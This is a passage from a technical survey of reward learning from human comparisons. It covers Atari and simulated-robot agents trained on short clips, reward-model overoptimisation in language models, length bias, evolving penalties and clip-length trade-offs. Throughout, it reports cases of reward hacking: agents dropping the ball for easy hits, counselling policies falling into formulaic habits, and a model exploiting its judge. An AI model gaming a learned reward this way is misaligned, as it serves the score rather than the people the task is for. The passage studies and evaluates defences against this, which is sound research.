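One would expect such drops from the number of comparisons. The published schedule implies about 50 comparisons per round at the start of training but only about five at the end. Five comparisons use ten clips, or 17 seconds of footage from nearly two hours of play. An exploit that fills half of that play will appear in about five of the ten clips, but one that fills 1% will appear only about once every ten rounds, so it can spread for a million steps before the first correction.

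A delay like this does no harm in a video game, but it would matter for a robot that can injure someone, because online comparisons correct a behaviour only after the agent has tried it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, written by several of the same researchers, warns that real tasks have outcomes an agent must avoid altogether. It also says the greatest weakness of the approach may be that it is unclear whether better reward models can overcome such exploits in practice.

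Online comparisons also cannot teach the reward model about successes that the agent never achieves. In Private Eye, adding online comparisons to the expert's recordings led to lower scores than imitation alone. The agent did well only when the automatic comparisons with the expert's clips were also included. Those clips showed the expert scoring points that the agent rarely scored in its own play.

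Most of the evidence comes from synthetic labels, and the results with human raters were less favourable. Ibarz and colleagues did one run per game and schedule with human raters, who mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. In Pong and Breakout, the raters prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent could then sometimes increase its learned reward by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. This happened while comparisons were still being collected online. More comparisons from the same raters would not correct it, since the reward model had learned what they preferred.

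Tien and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against extending the Atari claim to other tasks. They began with a reward model trained on recorded episodes and used it to train a policy. They then took ten episodes from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the older episodes using synthetic labels, and updated both the reward model and the policy. After 50 repetitions, the reward model still predicted comparisons very accurately, but the policy still performed poorly.

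Tien and colleagues call this a preliminary exploration, and it does not identify the cause. The cause may be that some rules are too hard for the network to learn even from suitable examples. In their itch-scratching task, the robot must touch the right spot, move far enough between contacts and avoid pressing too hard. Adding comparisons, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant measurements did not produce a successful policy. Performance improved greatly when they added one input directly indicating whether the robot had just scratched the itch. In Hero, the corresponding event is a spider disappearing from the screen, which is probably much easier for a network to recognise.

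## Language models trained against a preference score

Language models learn from comparisons by the same method as the Atari agents, but raters usually compare complete responses instead of short clips. Developers give the model a prompt, sample two responses and ask a rater which is better. The reward model is usually a language model itself, altered to produce a single number for a prompt and a response. In the Bradley-Terry formula, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the scores of the two responses, with no sum over steps.

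*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) treats one prompt and one response as a complete episode, as is usual, so the rater sees the whole episode. But a reply in a conversation is a short part of a longer episode, and raters usually judge advice before anyone knows how it turned out.

Using one score per response makes credit assignment coarser. A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four responses score 3, 2, 2 and 1, the algorithm makes the first more likely and the last less likely. It raises the likelihood of every word in the first response, including an opening phrase that didn't affect the score.

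### How the true score rises and then falls

When a policy trains for long enough on an imperfect reward model, the learned score keeps rising while the true reward starts to fall. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure it in detail for language models. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised policies against these models and tracked the gold score.

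They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the language model unchanged, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned score.

To measure how far each policy had moved from its starting point, they used the KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

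Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the optimised policy gives response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)$ is the probability under the starting policy. The average is over the optimised policy's responses. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical. For best-of-n sampling it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.4 when $n = 10$ and about 10 when $n = 60{,}000$.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

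$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later harm. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so optimisation could go further before performance declined. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

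One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a small reward model choosing among the answers:

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer | Learned score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

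The gold score peaks at the correct answer and then falls, although the learned score nearly quadruples. The gold score later rises again because results for a single question are noisy. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Random error alone does not explain it. If the learned score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, the gold score would keep rising, on average by half as much as the learned score.

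Their experiment left open how much more optimisation each additional comparison makes safe. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answered this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. The formula comes from a simplified model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed reward. Training then amounts to picking the best of the responses that the comparisons provide information about, and the expected best of $M$ random draws grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

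More comparisons therefore help, but slowly, since increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. Letting $K$ grow much beyond $\log M$ gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. With error-free labels and the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, against 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. The theory also assumes that the pairs are chosen without information about the rewards, so it does not cover online comparisons from an improving policy.

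Methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, also have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall for these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

### Longer answers for a higher score

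A policy can easily exploit length. Longer answers are often more informative, so raters tend to choose them, and a reward model can learn to reward length itself. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this on three sets of comparisons: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD).

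To separate length from other improvements, they grouped responses of similar length and measured how much the learned score rose within each group. They also trained policies with a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length. Language models then compared the responses with those of the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
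| Average length after training on the learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight responses from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward for length alone thus reproduced most of the improvement. A preference for long answers among the judges can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT the policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens, while the longest of eight ordinary responses averaged 141 and did worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference, since repetitive padding would take the policy far from the starting model, so it had to lengthen its answers by adding description. Without the penalty, the win rate for length-only training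 fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

The bias toward longer answers was difficult to correct. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. The reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The same balancing hardly reduced the correlation on RLCD. Changes to the reinforcement learning stage shortened the responses, but the responses were still longer than the starting model's.

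*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to overvalue apologies, giving high scores to responses that contained them.

### Penalties that change during training

Much reinforcement learning for language models now uses tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Counselling and fiction have no such check, so preference reward models remain useful there. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested both tasks and introduced a method called Dynalize, which adds penalties while the policy trains:

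1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to reward.
2. If it finds a new habit in responses to at least two prompts, it can add one penalty to a list. Each penalty describes a behaviour in a sentence or two.
3. A smaller language model, the judge, checks every response against the current list.
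4. The software removes a penalty once no response in a sample triggers it.

The policy trains on the reward

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $h_j$ is 1 if penalty $j$ applies and 0 otherwise.

In the counselling task, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient. The reward model had learned from about 30,000 comparisons based on clinical psychologists' annotations. In the writing task, the policy wrote short stories. A public reward model, trained on human preferences, scored the stories. Each policy trained for 200 steps with 512 responses per step.

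Two benchmarks, both scored by language models, stood in for the true reward. MindEval simulates counselling conversations and rates them from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100.

| | Counselling: best | Counselling: final | Writing: best | Writing: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

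Without penalties, the learned score rose throughout training while the benchmark score rose and then fell. Adding penalties lowered the final learned score, but the benchmark score peaked higher and fell only slightly afterwards. Stopping the runs without penalties at their best benchmark score would have avoided the decline, but they still would not have matched Dynalize, and finding that point would have required a trustworthy benchmark.

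The same language model wrote the penalties and rated the benchmark conversations, which could have favoured Dynalize. Two other language models rated the same counselling conversations and found gaps at least as large near the end of training. No people rated the results, and the counselling comparison used only one run with penalties and one without. Part of the gain comes from a MindEval criterion that lowers scores for repetitive and formulaic language, much as the penalties do. On the other four criteria, Dynalize near the end of training led the best version of the ordinary policy by only 0.03 to 0.19 points.

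### Habits that spread

The ordinary counselling policy's replies became formulaic. The share beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Many replies restated at length what the patient had said, asked several questions at once or offered a menu of options. When one patient said that irritation had taken over, the ordinary policy replied with a long recap, a reminder of a family brunch and three exercises to choose from. The policy trained with Dynalize asked what the irritation had looked like.

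Dynalize wrote 20 penalties for counselling. More than 90% of the ordinary policy's final replies triggered at least one penalty, and the average was more than four per reply. The policy trained with penalties averaged fewer than two.

In the writing task, almost all of the ordinary policy's stories eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also appeared in the model's reasoning before it answered, although the reward model did not score that reasoning. The share of reasoning passages that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

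Some of these habits, such as beginning a reply with "Okay" or setting a story in space, are harmless in a single response. They become a problem when the model repeats them across many responses, which a rater comparing two replies to one message cannot see. A complete response can therefore be too short to reveal the problem, just as a two-second clip can.

Baldo and colleagues therefore tried multi-turn training. The policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as input, so it could in principle have penalized repetition. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. Including the earlier replies may not have helped because the reward model was probably trained on few comparisons in which repetition decided the choice. Even a full conversation also contains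 no evidence that hundreds of others begin the same way.

They also tried to correct the reward model itself with about 15,000 new pairs built from responses produced during training. Each preferred response triggered no penalty and had a high score from the old reward model, while each rejected response triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 comparisons, retrained the reward model and trained a policy against it.

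The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after, and the new policy hacked the retrained model too. Baldo and colleagues report that most of the new policy's habits were different from the old one's. One was to reply with almost nothing, as in "Night." or "Talk soon." But both policies asked several questions at once and restated the patient's words, so retraining had not fully removed the habits it targeted. Adding Dynalize again improved the results, both with the retrained reward model and in multi-turn training.

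### Why new comparisons helped in Atari but not here

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking in Atari only when they froze the reward model, which suggests that new comparisons should have helped here too. But Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model only once, then froze it while a policy trained for 200 steps. Their experiment is therefore closer to the frozen Atari test than to the Atari training with online comparisons, where the reward model changed after each of 500 rounds.

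Gao and colleagues estimated that if training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the final gold score is higher by $\beta d \log k$ than with a single round. This estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and that the distances add up, and it must fail once the rounds become very short. The new rounds also leave the $\alpha$ term unchanged, so they do not remove the ordinary noise in the reward model.

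The labels also differed. Most of the Atari runs used synthetic labels, so any exploit that showed up in a clip received a correct label. Baldo and colleagues used no new human judgements and took their labels from the list of penalties and the old reward model's scores. If the old reward model overrated a habit that was not yet on the list, responses with that habit were more likely to qualify as preferred, and retraining could reinforce the mistake.

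A language model also has far more ways to gain an undeserved score than an agent playing Hero. Points in Hero come from a few kinds of events, and a few examples of near misses can teach the reward model what does not count. A response can go wrong in its tone, length, structure or content, and correcting one bad habit leaves many others possible.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), followed the Atari procedure more closely. In each of four rounds, a gold model compared responses that the current policy gave to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers then trained a new reward model and a new policy. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round, especially when each reward model learned from the comparisons of all rounds so far. But most of the gains had faded after three rounds, and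 every design still showed some overoptimisation after four. The models were small (the policy had 410 million parameters), so the result may not carry over exactly to larger ones.

New comparisons can therefore help language models too, if their labels are reliable and they are collected often enough to keep up with changes in the policy. In the counselling study, the list of penalties is the closest counterpart to the online comparisons in Atari, because it changed as the policy developed new habits. It has the same limitation, since Dynalize can penalise a habit only after it has appeared.

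### KL penalties, ensembles and pessimism

Three other defences try to limit the damage from errors that no comparison has yet corrected.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

The penalty measures how much the policy has changed, not whether the change is good. Suppose 1% of replies began with "Okay" before training and 60% did afterwards. This habit alone requires a KL divergence of at least 2.1, as much as choosing the best of 21 responses. A penalty strict enough to prevent the habit would also prevent useful changes of the same size.

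Song and colleagues showed that a small KL divergence is not enough when coverage is poor. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove a similar result for several methods that train directly on comparisons. Their example has three possible responses, and most of the data concern the best one. A bad response appears in very few comparisons and may win them by chance. About one time in ten, such a mistake leads the trained policy to lose more than 0.15 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, even though the best available policy is close to the starting model. The result allows the data to come from a different model, as is common in practice.

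Ackermann and colleagues report that the KL penalty slows training and that recent models omit it for tasks with rule-based rewards. They propose *gradient regularisation* instead, which penalises the policy when small changes to its parameters would sharply change the learned score. Such sensitivity often reflects errors in the reward. In one run, a small model learned to exploit the language model judging its mathematics answers. The gradient grew as the true reward collapsed, and regularisation prevented the collapse. Regularisation outperformed a KL penalty across their experiments, but their theory does not rule out broad regions where the reward model is consistently wrong.

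Neither method corrects the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about the KL penalty and recommends improving the reward signal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues for combining such methods with a better reward, since a better reward can still fail under strong enough optimisation.

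An **ensemble** combines the scores of several reward models. Suppose three models give an ordinary response 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a strange one 0, 1.5 and 5. The strange response has the higher average, 2.17 against 2.0, but the ordinary response ranks higher under a cautious rule that uses the lowest score, 1.9 against 0.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats such rules as versions of one idea, in which the reward model gives a range of possible rewards and training uses a single value that allows for the uncertainty. One of its two approaches is a form of robust optimisation for which the standard formula is

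$$r_{\text{cautious}} = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\tau}\right]$$

The average is over the possible rewards $r$. A very large $\tau$ gives their ordinary average, and a $\tau$ close to zero gives the lowest reward. With $\tau = 1$, the ordinary response in the example gets 2.0 and the strange one gets 0.89.

An ensemble of reward models helps only if its members disagree when they are wrong. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), earlier experiments showed that combining scores cautiously can greatly reduce overoptimisation, particularly when labels contain errors. But the paper also cites a study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors, partly because all its members came from the same language model.

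**Pessimism** lowers the score of responses that the comparisons cover poorly. Cautious ensembles are one way to do this. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes another method, for best-of-n sampling, that subtracts a small amount from the scores of typical responses and a large amount from those of unusual ones. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the reward model to give the policy's responses low scores while training the policy to raise those scores.

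Rashidinejad and Tian's method gives more weight to responses that are well covered in the training data and less to labels that seem unreliable. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, it scored up to 13 points higher than direct preference optimisation, a standard method that does not use a separate reward model.

Too much pessimism makes the policy avoid good responses merely because they are rare in the data. Pessimism also depends on recognising what is unfamiliar. In the robot tasks of Tien and colleagues, the policy learned to exploit the network used for this recognition. Pessimism would probably do little about the "Okay" habit, because each reply that begins this way looks ordinary.

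## One-to-two-second clips in games and simulated robots

People who rate a language model usually read a complete response. Christiano and colleagues showed their raters only short clips of an episode, lasting 1.7 seconds for Atari games and 1.5 seconds for simulated robots. Several agents trained on such clips played badly, but in most of these cases another cause fits the evidence better than the length of the clips.

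### Choosing the length

Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons of longer clips were much more useful per clip but much less useful per frame. Part of the reason is that the rater only names the better clip, however much footage they have watched. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) analyses a related case, in which every segment of an episode gets its own label. Cutting the episode into more segments speeds up learning greatly if the label is a thumbs up or down, but hardly helps if the label is the segment's total reward.

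Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length based on how long raters took to judge. Raters needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, but for longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers tried to use the shortest length at which judging time grew this way.

To see why that length is efficient, suppose comparing two clips of that length takes four seconds. Halving the clips would save almost no time, because the rater would still have to work out what is going on, and each answer would be based on half as much footage. Doubling them would raise the time to eight seconds, in which the rater could have compared two pairs of the original length. Those two comparisons would cover the same number of frames but give two answers instead of one, which is more useful. In practice, the average answer took three to five seconds, so 5,500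 comparisons of an Atari game required about five hours.

This rule saves raters' time, but it does not test whether a clip shows everything that matters to the goal. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, include both considerations in one formula. Their method trains a policy directly on comparisons of clips, without a reward model. They assume that a rater judges a clip by the rewards inside it plus an estimate of what the agent will earn afterwards, and that this estimate is wrong by at most $\nu$. If the rater can watch $N$ steps in all and each clip has $L$ steps, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

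$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The first term grows with clip length because there are fewer clips to average over when each is longer. The second term shrinks because what follows a longer clip is further in the future and counts for less. With the Atari discount factor of 0.99, a 25-step clip leaves 79% of the rater's error, and halving the error takes a 70-step clip.

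The first term also shrinks as $N$ grows, so a larger labelling budget favours longer clips. Assmus and colleagues tested clips of 5 to 40 steps on the running robot HalfCheetah with six budgets, and the best length rose with the budget. A program supplied the labels and counted the rewards that actually followed each clip, so the experiment does not show how well people can estimate those rewards.

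### Comparing single frames

In another ablation, Christiano and colleagues cut the clips down to a single step, but only for the simulated robots, because the Atari reward model needs several successive frames as input. With 700 synthetic labels and five runs per task, single steps gave very different results from clips, and they concluded that matching the usual performance would have taken significantly more comparisons.

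This result is only weak evidence about whether people need context, because the labelling program read the true reward of each step and could not be confused by a still image. The longer clips probably helped mainly by giving the reward model more behaviour to learn from. 700 comparisons of single steps cover only 1,400 steps of behaviour, while 700 comparisons of 1.5-second clips cover between 21,000 and 84,000, depending on the task.

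Longer clips were also more informative per comparison in later experiments. *PEBBLE* (2021) reports that they gave a more useful signal than single steps for a four-legged walking robot, and suggests that they provide more context.

Knox and colleagues tested clip lengths from 1 to 20 steps on 30 randomly generated grid tasks, with synthetic labels based on partial return. Longer clips tended to perform better. The rank correlation between length and performance, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, averaged 0.80 with error-free labels and 0.51 with noisy ones. They suspect a trade-off, since a longer clip covers more steps but makes it harder to assign credit among them. In their small tasks, the extra coverage mattered more.

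People may need longer clips than a program does. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated individual clips of simulated robots. For Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling, the researchers judged 50 steps too short for assessing behaviour. They allowed up to 200 steps, but no more, because much longer clips tend to make reward learning harder. This was a design choice, and they report no comparison of the two lengths.

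### What the raters had to ignore

Christiano and colleagues asked every Atari rater to play the game for five minutes first, because short clips often do not show what a game is about. They then gave raters a short guide to the good and bad events in each game. In Seaquest, for example, shooting fish and picking up divers were good, and running out of air was very bad.

The instructions told raters to choose the clip in which better things happened, and to decide only on "actions you actually witness in the clip." Raters were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, how many lives it had left and what level it had reached. They were to treat a clip that showed the agent dying as bad, but one that began just after the death as average play.

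These rules suit the formula that turns choices into scores because it adds up the rewards of the steps inside a clip. Without them, a rater might prefer aimless play on level three to good play on level one, and the reward model would then give higher rewards to the aimless steps.

The same rules remove information by design. Suppose two clips show equally good shooting, but one ends with a torpedo about to hit the agent. The rater should declare a tie, even though anyone who has played the game will recognise the danger. The reward model can therefore learn about torpedoes only from clips that show the hit, and the reinforcement learning algorithm must then learn which earlier actions led to it.

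Some later researchers worded the instructions differently. Raters in *Uni-RLHF* (2024) pick the clip that is "more helpful for achieving the goal of the agent", so they can count progress that has not yet produced a result.

### Q\*bert: clips that confuse people

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies. Christiano and colleagues trained an agent with 5,500 human comparisons, but it never got past the first level. They suggest that short clips of this game may be confusing and hard to judge.

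With the same number of synthetic labels on clips of the same length, the agent scored about 13,000 points, close to the result of training on the true reward. The clips therefore showed enough of the events that earn points for a program to judge them. If clip length caused the failure, it did so by making the game hard for people to follow.

Christiano and colleagues list other reasons why human comparisons did somewhat worse than synthetic ones across the Atari games. Raters made mistakes, and raters of the same run were inconsistent with each other. They also worked at uneven rates, so many labels could come from one narrow stage of the agent's training. Any of these problems could have affected the human result on Q\*bert, which comes from a single run.

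Ibarz and colleagues later used human raters for Q\*bert, with the same clip length and the same instruction to judge only what the clip showed. This time human comparisons worked about as well as synthetic ones, so short clips do not make the game impossible to teach. But these agents used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and also learned from recordings of an expert playing, which help greatly in Q\*bert. The recordings may have made up for clips that were just as confusing as before.

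### Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge: what raters rewarded

Ibarz and colleagues found that human comparisons worked clearly worse than synthetic ones in three games. In two of these, Pong and Breakout, raters preferred hitting the ball to scoring points, which could make it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball.

Dropping the ball can increase the agent's average reward. Suppose the reward model gives 1 for a hit and −0.3 for a lost ball. In ordinary play, the agent hits the ball once every 40 steps and averages 0.025 per step. If it drops the ball after each hit and the restart brings another hit within 20 steps, it gets at least 0.7 every 20 steps, or 0.035 per step.

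The raters had some reason to favour hits. Christiano and colleagues' guide for Breakout begins with hitting the ball and only then mentions breaking blocks. Short clips may have strengthened the preference, because many show no point being scored, which leaves a hit as the only good event to compare. When neither clip showed a point, the labelling program declared a tie, and agents trained on its labels learned both games better. Longer clips would show a point more often, but raters could still value hits too highly.

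Two other differences between people and the program could have contributed. Ibarz and colleagues collected human labels only about every six hours, or about every 12 rounds of training, whereas synthetic labels arrived after every round. An exploit therefore had longer to spread before anyone could correct it. In Pong, the run with all 6,800 human comparisons did significantly better than the run with half as many, so a shortage of labels may explain part of the gap.

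In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a dangerous underground building. Dying does not reduce the game score, but the raters penalised it, and the agent became passive. A death is easy to see in a 1.7-second clip, so the clips did not hide it. The raters wanted something different from what the score measures.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested the effect of mistaken labels by corrupting synthetic labels at the raters' error rate of 5% to 10%. This did little harm in most games but badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are rare in that game, so most pairs of clips should be labeled ties. If 5 pairs in 100 differ in points and a rater wrongly records a preference for 5 of the tied pairs, half of the recorded preferences are false.

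The raters also seemed to favour clips in which the agent explored in particular directions. They meant to help, but this trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Clip length could matter here, since a two-second clip rarely shows whether exploring in a given direction is useful, but Ibarz and colleagues did not test longer clips.

Rewarding progress before it earns points can also work well. In the racing game Enduro, the player scores by passing other cars, and Christiano and colleagues' raters rewarded any progress towards passing one. An agent trained on the true reward had trouble discovering how to pass cars by random exploration, and the agent trained on the raters' comparisons outperformed it.

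### Seaquest: never coming up for air

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, and collects divers. The submarine must surface before its air runs out, and surfacing with six divers earns a bonus. The agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on comparisons never learned to surface. With synthetic labels and an expert's recordings, they scored about 500 points, while the same algorithm trained on the true reward scored 12,400.

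Ibarz and colleagues say the agent failed to surface mainly because they had removed the boundaries between episodes. Normally, the end of a game also ends the agent's chance to earn reward, which gives it a strong reason to stay alive. Here a new game began at once in the same episode, and the agent received only a small penalty when a game ended. If surfacing takes as long as shooting five fish and the penalty equals the reward for three, the agent does better by letting its air run out. People judging short clips might also undervalue surfacing, because it interrupts the shooting and pays off only later.

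The second cause they name is that comparisons did not show how much more the divers' bonus is worth than shooting enemies. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. To learn the difference, the reward model needs other pairs that link the two amounts.

The short clips may have contributed to this second problem. Comparing a clip of the agent shooting ten enemies with a clip of the bonus would indicate whether the bonus is worth more than ten enemies. But an agent can shoot only a few enemies in 1.7 seconds, so such comparisons would be rare.

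Agents can also fail to surface when they train on the game score, without clips or raters. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Population* (2017) describes agents that dived to the bottom, shot fish and never came up. Their median score was 960. They were trained with evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a network and keeps moving in the directions that raise the score. They got stuck because surfacing means giving up points for a while. When the researchers rewarded new behaviour instead of points, the agents surfaced in all five runs. Rewarding both new behaviour and points raised the median score to 2,330.

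*Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) describes another Seaquest agent that had not learned to surface, and whose decisions seemed to depend little on the display of remaining air. However, an agent studied in *Graying the black box* (2016) did surface when its air ran critically low. Seaquest is therefore hard for some training methods even with a perfect reward, and the missing episode boundaries further reduced the benefit of surfacing.

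### Agreement over 25 and 1,000 steps

Ibarz and colleagues also tested more directly how well the learned reward measured longer play. They held the policy and reward model from a successful run fixed and added up the learned and true rewards over stretches of 25 steps, the length of a clip, and 1,000 steps, a little more than a minute. If the two rewards agreed perfectly, a plot of one total against the other would be a straight line.

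With synthetic labels, the totals generally agreed well, especially over longer stretches. In Enduro this was also true with human labels. In Q\*bert, the reward model trained on human labels did not distinguish between changing one cube and changing two over 25 steps, but it agreed well with the game score over 1,000 steps. The pattern was similar in Hero. With human labels, the exceptions were Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, the three games where the raters' aims differed from the score.

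Reward models trained only on 1.7-second clips usually agreed with the score more closely over a minute of play than over a single clip. If the clips had hidden something that decided the score, agreement should have been worse over the minute, so this is strong evidence against blaming clip length in general.

Agreement can improve over longer stretches because some errors cancel. If the reward model gives its score three steps before the game awards the points, as in the earlier example from Hero, the two totals disagree in 21% of the 25-step stretches that include the score, the points or both, but in only 0.6% of such 1,000-step stretches. Errors that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low also partly cancel. If these errors are independent, a stretch 40 times as long has about 40 times as many points but a typical total error only about 6.3 times as large.

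But errors in timing cancel only while the policy keeps producing both the moment that the reward model rewards and the moment that earns the true reward. Suppose an agent in Hero fires 20 shots at spiders and hits with 19, and the reward model gives a point as each shot approaches its target. The learned total is 20 and the true total, counted in hits, is 19. A new policy that fires 40 shots but turns away each time, so that none hit, could receive a learned total of 40 and a true total of 0. Agents trained on frozen reward models exploited errors of this kind. Close agreement between the learned and true totals over a minute shows that a reward model can be used to measure the policy it was trained with, but not that it can safely be used to train another.

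### How much clip length explains

The researchers attribute only the Q\*bert failure to short clips, and only tentatively. Raters' aims, mistaken labels and removed episode boundaries better explain the other failures, although longer clips might have helped with the value of divers in Seaquest and the choice of direction in Montezuma's Revenge. A direct test would give human raters longer clips of the same Atari game while holding their total working time fixed, but neither team reports doing this.

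Even that test would cover only a limited range of goals, because nearly everything that counts towards an Atari score or a simulated robot's true reward is visible within two seconds. Good results on these tasks therefore cannot show that short clips are enough when the goal depends on how events far apart in an episode relate to each other.

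## A small task whose goal no comparison of short clips can reveal

The agents that never surfaced in Seaquest may have undervalued the divers' bonus because a comparison shows which clip is worth more, but not how much more. Knox and colleagues prove that this limitation cannot always be overcome. For any fixed clip length, there is a task in which error-free comparisons fit two reward functions equally well, even though the two functions have opposite optimal choices.

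Raters in the proof can compare every possible pair of clips any number of times, so poor coverage is not the cause. Every reward in the task arrives in a single step that a clip can show, so no event is hidden either. The proof does assume that raters judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it.

### The two-step version

Suppose every clip is two steps long. The task is a short corridor with a start, square 1, square 2 and an end. At the start, the agent can quit immediately for a reward of −6 or walk three steps to the end. It can also step back, for the same reward as a step forward. Once the task is over, the agent only waits, for a reward of 0.

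| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| One step of walking | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Quitting | −6 | −6 |
| Walking all the way to the end | −4.5 | −7.5 |
| Best choice | Walk | Quit |

Only 11 two-step clips are possible. In seven of them the agent walks for both steps. Two of these go forward (start–1–2 and 1–2–end), one goes back (2–1–start), and four turn around (start–1–start, 1–start–1, 1–2–1 and 2–1–2).

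| What the clip shows | Number of clips | Sum under A | Sum under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting after the task is over | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The last step to the end, then waiting | 1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Two steps of walking | 7 | −3 | −5 |
| Quitting, then waiting | 1 | −6 | −6 |
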